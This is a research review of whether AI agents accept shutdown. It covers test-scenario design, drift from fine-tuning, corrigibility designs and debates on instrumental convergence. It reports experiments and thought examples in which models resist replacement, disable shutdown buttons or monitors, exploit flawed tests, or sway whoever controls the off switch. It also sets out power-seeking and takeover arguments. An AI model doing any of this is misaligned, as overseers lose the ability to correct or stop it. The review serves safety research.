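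### Scenarios tuned to produce misbehaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they had to rewrite the environments until some appeared. This can lead to circular analysis, in which the data used to choose a scenario also seem to confirm a hypothesis about it.

Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, and the model has a 2% chance of misbehaving on each run, whichever version it is given. The tester runs each version 50 times. There is an 80% chance that at least one version shows three or more cases of misbehavior, a rate of 6% or higher. Suppose the tester picks a version with three cases, removes the threat, runs it another 50 times and sees one case. The threat will seem to have tripled the rate, although it had no effect.

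Repeating both conditions with fresh runs would expose this error, but another could remain. If the tester had adjusted the wording until it worked well with the threat, the same wording might work less well without the threat for reasons unrelated to self-preservation. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues judged each revision on random combinations of the 12 features and on randomly chosen models. They believe this protects their comparisons between features, but not the absolute rates, which still come from environments chosen because models misbehave in them.

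The options a test offers can be just as leading. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a well-known experiment in which 16 models faced replacement and could preserve their goal only through harmful action. The review notes that this setup may elicit problem-solving instead of self-preservation. The blocked variant in *Instrumental Choices* raises the same doubt, although the agent could always report that it was stuck.

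### When developers train a model further

The experiments so far change a model's surroundings. Further training, which changes the model itself, is the closest practical equivalent to the change of objective that the margin rule covers.

Training unrelated to safety can change a model's answers about shutdown and power. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to solve maths or programming problems. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour before and after training, including whether the models chose answers that accept correction, seek power or avoid shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example solutions, changed the measures by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, where the model earns a reward for correct solutions of its own, changed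 them by an average of 1.5 points. Answers about safety and control were among the most affected by supervised fine-tuning. The changes were for the better about as often as for the worse, so the training didn't push the models towards power-seeking in general.

The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely fair. The supervised runs used about twice as many training steps and two to four times the learning rate, which may partly explain why those models drifted further. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and they used multiple-choice questions to score the answers on power and shutdown. A model's choice between two answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it has access to a terminal.

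Adding a penalty for moving the model's token probabilities away from those of the original reduced the drift. With the strongest penalty, the average change in two of the models fell from 4.7 points to 2.3. The penalty limits almost the same quantity as the language-model theorem, which depends on how much probability moves between tokens. If the penalised divergence averages D per token, the average share of probability that moves is at most √(D/2). The earlier example of a 1,000-token conversation allowed an average shift of at most 0.00002, so D would have to be below about 10⁻⁹. The penalty also applies only to the training problems, so it doesn't limit how much the probabilities change in a conversation about shutdown.

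Training a model on narrowly harmful material has a more dramatic effect. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code or give bad advice in one field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice about subjects such as car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had a similar result. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the effect completely.

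*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both among the largest. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem. Elcock and colleagues doubt that early stopping would help as much with the ordinary drift they measured, because much of it had already happened by the time their models learned the task.

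*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides the most useful result for judging stability. It compares four models with different pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some initially gave far fewer misaligned answers than others, but all four became misaligned to a comparable degree after further training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice on extreme sports. The models' initial rates of misaligned answers therefore did not show how well their alignment would withstand this training.

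None of these experiments measured how far the model's objective had moved, or tested whether the model has an objective that a reward function could describe. The results are a reason for developers to repeat their shutdown tests after every round of training, but they don't provide a value for δ in the margin rule.

### Why these rates are not the quantities in the theorems

These studies measure how often an agent behaved in a particular way within a limited run, whereas the shutdown probability is the chance that it ever stops. Google DeepMind counted an agent as non-compliant if it saved its answers before shutting down, even though such an agent's shutdown probability could be 1.

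Each rate also depends on the mix of situations that the testers chose. *Instrumental Choices* blocked the official route in one-eighth of its runs. If it had blocked the route in half of them, the overall rate would have been about 10.5% instead of 5.1% with the same models. To estimate a shutdown probability, testers need starting situations in the proportions that the agent will meet in use. Developers may know these proportions from their records, but no public benchmark reproduces them.

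These studies measure the loss of safety but not the distance, which is the size of the change that caused it. The odds ratio of 11 for a blocked route is a large effect, but the change was also large, because an action that used to complete the task now fails every time. Turning one certain outcome into another adds 2 to the on-policy distance, which is enough for the language-model theorem to allow a complete loss of shutdown. The rewording in Google DeepMind's experiment raised compliance by 93 points while leaving the machine unchanged, but nobody recorded how far it moved the model's embeddings.

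The theorems also cover every change up to a certain size, whereas experiments test only the changes someone thought to try. For a fixed model, testers with access to the weights could use the same experiments to narrow this gap between the theorems and the experiments. They could record how much probability moves at each token when they change a feature, then compare the loss they observe with the loss that the visit-counting limit allows.

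## Choosing a design that keeps shutdown acceptable

Tests can estimate how much change an existing agent tolerates before it stops accepting shutdown. Developers can also try to design an agent that tolerates more change. Several proposed designs come with a proof that an ideal version of the agent accepts shutdown. A real agent's objective and environment will differ slightly from those assumed in the proof, so the main question about each design is what it still guarantees despite those differences.

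### Rewarding shutdown

The simplest design gives the agent a reward b for shutting down when someone asks. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that carrying on is worth 10. If b is below 10, the robot does better by refusing. If b is above 10, it complies, but it may have a reason to provoke a request, for instance by knocking over a vase. If provoking a request takes one step, during which the robot earns nothing, doing so is worth 0.9b, which is more than 10 when b is above about 11.1.

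A reward of 10.5 therefore works, but with little margin. If the robot finds a spare battery that raises its earnings to 1.2 per step, carrying on is worth 12 and it refuses to stop. If its earnings fall to 0.9 per step, carrying on is worth 9 but provoking a request is worth 9.45, so it knocks over the vase to provoke one. A more far-sighted robot has an even narrower safe range. With γ = 0.99, b has to be between 100 and about 101. If the robot can provoke a request without interrupting its cleaning, no value of b is safe.

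At the extreme, shutdown is so attractive that the agent does nothing else. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. It defines death as the end of all observations and actions, and proves that death affects the agent's choices in the same way as entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. If the agent's rewards are never negative, it avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, provided it has a better option. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

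Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses the agent's behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change behaviour, but here the reward for death stays at 0 while the others fall.

This design tolerates errors unusually well. Suppose every state except "off" has a reward of −1 or lower. If no reward changes by as much as 0.5, running still yields less reward per step than being off, so the agent still shuts down at once. Unlike the limit from the margin rule, this one doesn't shrink as the discount factor rises. But the agent never does any work, and giving it positive rewards for working also gives it a reason to keep running.

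Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that has to learn how its environment works. As long as it survives, its estimate of the chance that its current course will kill it falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. A design that relies on the agent expecting shutdown could therefore become less effective the longer the agent runs.

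### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) tries to reward an agent for accepting shutdown without making it want shutdown. In the main example, an agent can reach its target only by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. An ordinary agent goes straight to the target and ignores any request. If developers make it unable to ignore requests, it presses the button first. If they offer a large reward for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile until a request arrives.

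The transformation changes the agent's goal in four steps:

1. With every action, the agent can choose to accept or refuse requests that arrive through approved channels. Refusing is free, so the agent no longer has a reason to spend time on the button.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how much discounted reward it would earn under the original goal if it took that action and refused all requests.
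3. Developers set the discount factor to zero and pay the agent the predicted amount as soon as it chooses an action, whether it accepts requests or refuses them.
4. They add a bonus if it accepts.

The table shows the effect with invented values and a bonus of 1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Payment after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
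| Press the button first, refuse requests | 7 | 7 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 7 | 8 |
| Go straight to the target, accept requests | 2 | 9 |

Going straight to the target and accepting shutdown requests now gives the agent the highest reward. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not a request arrives, so a large bonus doesn't make it seek shutdown.

Hudson proves that, until the first request, the transformed agent can do as well at the original task as before. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal. It also assumes that an action has the same effects on the environment whichever goal the agent has.

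Prediction errors can't make this agent refuse a request, since accepting and refusing use the same prediction and only accepting earns the bonus. But they can make it press the button. In the table, the agent loses 1 by pressing the button, so it will press it if it overestimates the value of doing so by more than 1. If the button were directly on its route, the agent would lose nothing by pressing it, and a tiny error could make it do so. Hudson recommends making sure that the agent would lose at least a little by using any method of blocking requests.

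The design is more fragile if training leaves the agent caring about later rewards. Suppose a shutdown request is certain to arrive now, and the agent expects a reward of 9 on every later step if it keeps running. Accepting earns it the bonus of 1 but loses it future rewards worth 9γ/(1 − γ), so it refuses once its discount factor γ is above 0.1. A larger bonus raises this limit, but never above 0.5, because it also increases the rewards the agent would lose. This calculation is not Hudson's. Hudson thinks it reasonable to expect networks to be short-sighted unless training teaches them otherwise, but acknowledges that this is uncertain.

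### Experiments with the transformation

Hudson compared five kinds of agent in a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares. The agents had to cross two tiles, each of which had a 90% chance of triggering shutdown. Only one tile was an approved channel, and each had a button that disabled it. The intended behaviour was to disable the unapproved tile and accept shutdown from the approved one. Reaching the goal earned 32. The small reward for accepting shutdown was 2, the large one was 128, and the transformation's bonus was 8. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times and tested it with every combination of active tiles:

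| Agent | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, only approved tile active | Reached goal, only unapproved tile active | Reached goal, neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 89% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Small shutdown reward | 6% | 8% | 97% | 98% |
| Large shutdown reward | 9% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 2% | 63% | 100% |
| Standard | 6% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

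The approved tile worked only 90% of the time, and the transformed agents accepted about as often as that allowed. When only the approved tile was active, the agents that couldn't refuse pressed its button in 80% of runs.

The large reward didn't make the agents seek shutdown in this game, although returning to the tile would have earned them the most. They usually refused the request and went to the goal. All the agents had first practised on 512 runs in which they refused every request, and the large reward apparently didn't undo this habit. The experiment therefore compares how well the methods worked in one particular training process, and perfect optimisers may behave differently.

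The four combinations of tiles are also a weak test of stability, because all of them appeared equally often in training. Someone would have to move the tiles and buttons to find out whether the transformed agents still accept shutdown in a layout they haven't seen.

In a second game, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered a request to update the agent's policy. The acceptance rate was 98% with the transformation and 96% with the large reward. This time the large reward had the expected side effect, as agents often ignored ripe fruit beside them to reach fruit that triggered requests. Agents that couldn't refuse requests avoided this fruit, picking 0.3 on average, compared with 7.8 for standard agents.

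Hudson also described the transformed goal in prompts to three language models, without training them. The models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed such a plan. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, that fell to 1%, though they still tried to exploit the tests in 92% of cases. The models may simply have been following the prompt, since a few sentences of ordinary instructions had an equally large effect in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment.

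### Ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment. The proof considers an agent with a discount factor above zero and adds three features to its environment:

- an action that shuts the agent down, after which its reward is always 0
- an action that tampers with its rewards, fixing every later one at more than twice the highest genuine reward
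- catastrophic states, which people consider terrible but which give the agent a positive reward

The agent won't shut down if it expects more than 0 reward from continuing. It will tamper with its rewards whenever it can, because nothing else gives it as much reward. If the only route to a very large reward leads through a catastrophic state, it will take that route. Together, these choices violate the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility.

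The result leaves open whether a single reward can work in an environment without these features, as it does in finish-or-idle. It also doesn't cover Hudson's agents, whose discount factor is zero.

Nayebi proposes an agent with five separately scored objectives. In order of priority, it should wait for approval before acting, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid changing what it could achieve on other goals, and do its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores.

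Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score is between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval instead of acting raises the first score from −1 to 1, which adds 14 to the weighted total. At worst, the agent loses 8 on truthfulness, 3 on avoiding impact and 2 on its task. Waiting therefore scores at least 1 point higher, whatever the task.

Because the weighted total is still a single number, the impossibility argument would apply to this design too if the agent could replace its scores with a high constant. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent cannot overwrite its objectives. Nayebi accepts that attackers might overwrite them, and proves that no program can determine, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave.

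In practice, the agent would have to learn the five scores from data. If it makes only one decision, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the margins by which waiting, truthfulness and avoiding impact win. With the weights above, they are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the limit is about 12%.

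The scoring error in this formula is the largest error across all possible situations. The paper's abstract instead refers to mean-squared error, which is an average and much easier to measure. An agent could have a small average error on test data but a very large error in an unfamiliar situation, so the guarantee holds in a new environment only if the scores remain accurate there.

The guarantee is much weaker when the agent makes a series of decisions, because it might accept a lower score now for a higher score later. To rule this out, Nayebi requires each margin to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the largest possible total for one decision. In the example, W is 20, so with γ = 0.9 each margin would have to exceed 360.

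No choice of weights can meet the requirement if the discount factor γ is 1/9 or more. The margin for avoiding impact is always smaller than the fourth weight, while W is more than four times that weight because the three weights above it are larger. Nayebi claims that suitable weights exist for discount factors up to 1/3 in the most favourable case, but the argument raises one weight at a time. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but capping the total for every decision would also limit the margins.

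Even with a low discount factor, small errors can matter a lot over several decisions. With γ = 0.1 and ten decisions, one factor in the upper bound on the failure probability is about 1.1 billion. A failure at the tenth decision has almost no effect on the agent's discounted reward, so an agent can be close to optimal and still fail there.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes removing the agent's reason to care about shutdown. In his model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent someone from pressing it, or press it itself. In Thorstad's explanation of the resulting theorem, an agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if it has neither preference.

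Thornley therefore proposes that agents should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens in one run. Such an agent prefers earning 5 in ten steps to earning 3 in ten steps, but it has no preference between either of these and earning 100 in fifty steps. No increase in the reward for the longer run creates a preference, whereas a slight increase would break a tie. In principle, the design therefore tolerates any error in the size of the rewards, provided that training has produced this pattern of preferences and the pattern persists in new surroundings.

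Thorstad questions whether the theorem shows a need for such agents. The theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. An agent that respected people's wishes might care, and it might also take a request to stop as evidence that continuing was dangerous. Thornley argues that training agents to dislike interfering with the button would be difficult. Thorstad responds that agents would need this specific training only if they were otherwise willing to ignore requests and cause a catastrophe. But if an agent accepts shutdown because it respects people's wishes, errors in how it learned that respect could lead it to resist shutdown.

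Hudson also objects that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. When it compares long trajectories, it considers only cases in which it is still running, however unlikely they are. It could therefore put effort into preparing for a future that will almost certainly never happen.

The proposal can also make an agent less useful. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents in gridworlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to collect as many coins as possible in the chosen run. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. But suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect 100. If it presses the button half the time, it collects 50.5 coins on average, about half of what it would collect by always pressing it.

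According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins an agent can expect to collect. He interprets this as compromising performance for safety. Some loss is hard to avoid, since an agent that extends its run whenever this earns more coins also has a reason to avoid shutdown. Whether the trained agents would give up coins to keep running matters more for safety, and the fact that they choose randomly between run lengths doesn't settle this.

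### Penalising gains in what an agent can achieve

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, keeps the task reward but penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. These other goals can be random reward functions. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses because avoiding shutdown is a gain. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that prevents the shutdown can pursue these goals far better than one that does nothing.

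Turner tested this in a gridworld where the agent shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off switch on the way to its goal. The full method left the switch alone, while a version that penalised only losses disabled it. A version that compared acting with doing nothing only one step ahead also disabled it. The agent would still have been running after one step either way, so the difference looked small. If the other goal was to stay on, the penalty for disabling the switch on the first step was 1 instead of 250.

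The agents that passed had a perfect model of the game and compared outcomes up to the ninth step. If shutdown came after the ninth step in a new environment, the penalty could again be too small. Nayebi's fourth objective adapts the same penalty to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

### Comparing the designs

The designs depend on different assumptions, so the best choice depends on which assumptions developers can check. Hudson's transformation has the most direct experimental evidence on accepting shutdown, but it only works if the agent stays short-sighted outside training. Thornley's proposal doesn't require this, so it could suit an agent that has to plan far ahead, if developers can accept the loss of performance.

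| Design | Main assumption | Change it can tolerate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown reward | Developers know how much carrying on is worth to the agent | About 5% in the robot's earnings, in the example | Mostly refused shutdown in one of Hudson's games; a large reward made agents seek updates in the other |
| Immediate shutdown | Every state except "off" has a negative reward | Reward errors below half the gap between running and being off | Proof for an idealised agent |
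| Corrigibility transformation | The agent ignores later payments, and blocking requests has a cost | Prediction errors smaller than that cost | Proof, two gridworlds and prompts to three language models |
| Ranked objectives | The scores are accurate in every situation, and the agent can't overwrite them | Small scoring errors over very few decisions | Proof |
| No preference between lengths | Training produces this pattern of preferences | Any change in rewards that leaves the pattern intact | Theorem and gridworld agents |
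| Attainable utility preservation | The agent correctly predicts the results of doing nothing | Errors in the task reward, if shutdown comes within its planning period | One gridworld with an off switch and four testing other side effects |

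## What stability results imply for the instrumental convergence argument

Designing agents to accept shutdown is worth the effort mainly if they would otherwise resist it. The instrumental convergence argument is the usual reason to expect resistance. The stability results seem to conflict with this argument, because some agents provably still accept shutdown after a small change. Whether they do conflict depends on what the instrumental convergence thesis claims.

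### Three versions of the thesis

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and very few want to rule the world.

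Arguments that AI will cause an existential catastrophe need the third claim. Thorstad argues that to fit it, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. Slightly wrong goals aren't enough. For example, a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

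The formal results bear mostly on the first two claims. Turner and colleagues' results about power support the first, since states with more options are useful under most reward functions. Their results about optimal policies come closer to the second, but they concern what is optimal for most reward functions, and applying them to agents requires some account of how agents get their rewards. Gunter and colleagues also address what agents will do, but only for an agent that already accepts shutdown. None of these results measures how much power an agent would take. For example, an agent that keeps itself running forever on a spare laptop and an agent that seizes a power station both fail Gunter and colleagues' test.

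### Objections to the counting argument

Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to support the third claim. One is that the theorems support a different step of the argument. Resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't simply switch off an agent that already wants to disempower humanity, but not why it would want to disempower anyone. Keeping options open is as useful to an agent that wants to save whales as to one with harmful goals.

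A possible reply is that an agent that people can't switch off has already taken some power from them, whatever it does next. *The Veto Variable* makes the similar point that an agent that regards its goal as settled expects to achieve less of it if people may override the agent at any time. Even an agent with a correctly specified goal of protecting human welfare could therefore gain by making an override less likely, for instance by influencing the few people who control the off switch. This connects shutdown avoidance to a loss of human control, though the loss might fall well short of catastrophe. The argument assumes that the agent sees no chance of an override correcting its mistakes. An agent unsure of its goal might prefer to leave the override in place.

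Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem that predicts most agents will avoid "off" also predicts that most will enter Dreamland. For example, with three rooms and 97 Dreamland states, an agent that cares only about where it ends up prefers Dreamland under 97% of the permutations of 100 different rewards.

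If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. In that case, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

A defender of the theorems could answer by using bisimulation to count only states that differ in some way the agent cares about. If every Dreamland state gives the same reward as "off", they are all bisimilar to it, and the whole network merges back into one state, while rooms with different rewards stay separate. But this repair requires knowing the agent's rewards, and the counting argument was attractive because it worked without them. Gunter and colleagues' theorem for near-optimal agents avoids this problem because it starts from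 a known reward function.

The remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. An agent with those two values swapped would rob her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but the longer list doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

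The margin rule partly supports him. Swapping 1 and −100 changes each value by 101, so the robber's values are not close to the helpful person's. But the example also assumes that upbringing gets all of a person's values right together. If training gets each value right or wrong independently, a longer list of values raises the risk, as it did for the agent with 99 rooms instead of three. A longer list hardly raises the risk if the errors share a cause, such as a poor grasp of morality.

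Thorstad expects capable agents to have a good enough grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model answered that it would not and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but weaker evidence of how a similar model would act as an agent with access to a laboratory.

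### Agents with random goals

Tarsney looks for a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards. His agents move through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, until they reach a final outcome. An agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility. At any point in the tree, it can choose from a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome.

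Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing the utilities at random. He requires every permutation of the utilities among the outcomes to be equally likely and rules out no range of utilities in advance. He also assumes that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Many probability distributions meet these conditions, and his results have to hold for all of them.

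He then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of positions in the tree. When a random agent must choose between two positions, the ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. He considers four ways one position can offer a wider range than another. Two of them involve a relabelled copy of a set of lotteries, made by swapping outcomes with each other throughout the set.

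| The more powerful position's set of lotteries | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Contains all the other position's lotteries and some more | Strict |
| Extends beyond the other set in every direction | Absolute |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other set and some more | Weak |
| Extends beyond a relabelled copy of the other set in every direction | Strict |

An example of the first kind, not from Tarsney, is an agent that can shut down now or keep running and choose later between shutting down and settling in one of two rooms. If no two outcomes have equal utility, two-thirds of random agents like one of the rooms best, so they keep running. The other third like being off best and are indifferent between shutting down now and later. If those agents toss a coin, five-sixths of all agents keep running at the first choice, although a third of all agents eventually shut down.

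Tarsney argues that survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and it could probably have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Resources such as money or computing capacity may give an agent the second kind of power if they improve its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would then accept at least a small risk to get those resources. Tarsney admits that both cases are somewhat idealised.

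Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of available lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair of positions and still be even weakly convergent. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of a third. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the other three with a sixth.

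An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and someone who knows nothing about the agents' goals can't know that.

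This problem matters less when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents would then get nearly everything they want. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better if future agents will have a good chance of gaining such power. Convergence may predict little in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable options.

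Whether an agent seeks power also depends on what it would lose by failing. Suppose its utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and an attempt to gain absolute power leads to the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. The expected utility of an attempt then equals its probability of success. An agent that expects 0.3 from cooperating will try if its chance of success is above 30%, but one that expects 0.9 will try only if its chance is above 90%. This calculation is not Tarsney's. Developers can therefore make an attempt less attractive by giving the agent more of what it wants when it cooperates, provided they know what it wants.

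An agent might also be averse to seeking power. Tarsney leaves such preferences out of his model and accepts that they would probably rule out absolute convergence, since an agent could dislike taking power more than it wanted anything power could bring. He thinks the weaker forms might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But developers know more, because they can train an agent to have the aversion and test whether it acts accordingly. How far the aversion extends beyond the tests is a question about that agent's stability.

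### A more sceptical model of random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) also draws an agent's desires at random but finds less convergence. In the main version of his model, the description of an outcome includes the agent's choice. Shutting down now and shutting down later are therefore different outcomes, and an agent may care about the difference. Tarsney's first kind of power can't arise in such a choice, because the two options share no lotteries.

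Gallow proves that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a one-off decision. With three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain result, while each of the other two could lead to any of thousands of results. The agent's likes and dislikes among those results mostly cancel out, so both uncertain options have roughly average utility. The certain result is better than average about half the time, and the agent then chooses it. Otherwise it chooses one of the uncertain options, so it chooses each of them about a quarter of the time. This is close to the minimum for three options, since Gallow proves that each of n options in such a decision has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen.

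A preference for certainty doesn't clearly favour survival. Gallow points out that keeping a highly disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. When an agent makes a series of choices, he finds two further biases, towards preserving its desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent might have less reason to resist retraining.

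*The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow that the incentive to survive doesn't depend on drawing goals at random. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that shuts down too early achieves less of it. This is true by definition, but it covers only goals that take time. In finish-or-idle, the agent gets its whole reward in one step and loses nothing by being off afterwards. *The Veto Variable* also concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

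The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes may be enough to make shutdown less likely, because an agent that is off has no more choices to make. Suppose agents can either shut down or keep running and pick one of two rooms. If they value the three outcomes independently at random, two-thirds of them keep running. Gallow stresses that this bias is different from a bias towards survival, but accepts that the two may coincide in particular decisions. The decision whether to shut down seems to be one of these.

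### Control of resources and robust plans

The word "power" also has several meanings. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes control over resources that matter to people from the ability to achieve a particular goal despite unexpected events. A traveller who can pay for a taxi has more of this ability than one who has to rely on the bus. The paper also describes a third kind of power, the ability to achieve many different goals, a concept useful to an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants.

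Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents with distant goals to make robust plans, but they doubt that these plans will usually involve taking control of resources. A mathematician would cross the street to get ten million dollars, but she might not spend years getting rich if that left her less time for theorems. Similarly, an AI that wanted to calculate pi might do better by supporting an economy that keeps producing better chips than by seizing the factories. They put the probability that an advanced AI seeks power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%, which is a personal estimate and not derived from a model.

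Their argument gives less reassurance about shutdown. They accept that an agent will probably want to survive, or have a successor with the same goal, until it has achieved what it wants. An operator with an off switch could upset its plan. They also say that an AI might act aggressively if it saw people as a genuine threat to its survival.

Robust planning can also make safe behaviour less stable. A good planner keeps its goal fixed and changes its means as circumstances change, so an agent that accepts shutdown only as a means to its goal may stop accepting it. An agent is more likely to keep accepting shutdown after a change if doing so is part of what it wants, or if every available alternative is clearly worse.

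### Whether convergence is a fact about plans or about agents

Some people argue that the danger comes from the task and doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

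Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, replies that this is a different claim from instrumental convergence, because "most" now refers to plans instead of goals. He argues that both claims need assumptions about how an agent chooses, which he calls its psychology. The world determines which plans would work and how much chance of success an agent gives up by being safe, but whether the agent accepts that loss depends on its psychology. If the best dangerous plan has a 95% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 90% chance, an agent that cares only about success chooses the dangerous plan, while one that rejects dangerous plans accepts the lower chance.

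One commenter on Turner's post objected that a count can still explain what happens in practice. Someone who closes a door between two equal containers of gas will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, because very few arrangements are that uneven. The chance is about 14% with 100 particles, but less than one in 10²² with 10,000. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door at the right moments could do better, but the count still explains well what happens with an ordinary door. Turner answered that the problem would still lie in how people generate programs or plans, since a different way of generating them could give a different result. The commenter agreed that it could, but thought the discussion left open whether building an AI was like closing an ordinary door.

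Whether the comparison holds depends on whether training is more like the ordinary door or the device that tracks particles. The count works for an ordinary door because the door moves independently of the particles. Training responds to an agent's behaviour, so it can favour safe agents far beyond their share of the count. But it responds only to behaviour that developers see and score. The ordinary door may be the better comparison for situations that never came up in training, and Krakovna and Kramar apply their version of the counting argument to those situations.

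### How stability and convergence fit together

Stability results and the convergence argument don't refute each other. Stability results apply to an agent that is already safe and don't explain how training could produce one. The convergence argument relies on a count of possible goals, which doesn't show how likely training is to produce each goal or how far a particular safe agent is from the nearest unsafe one.

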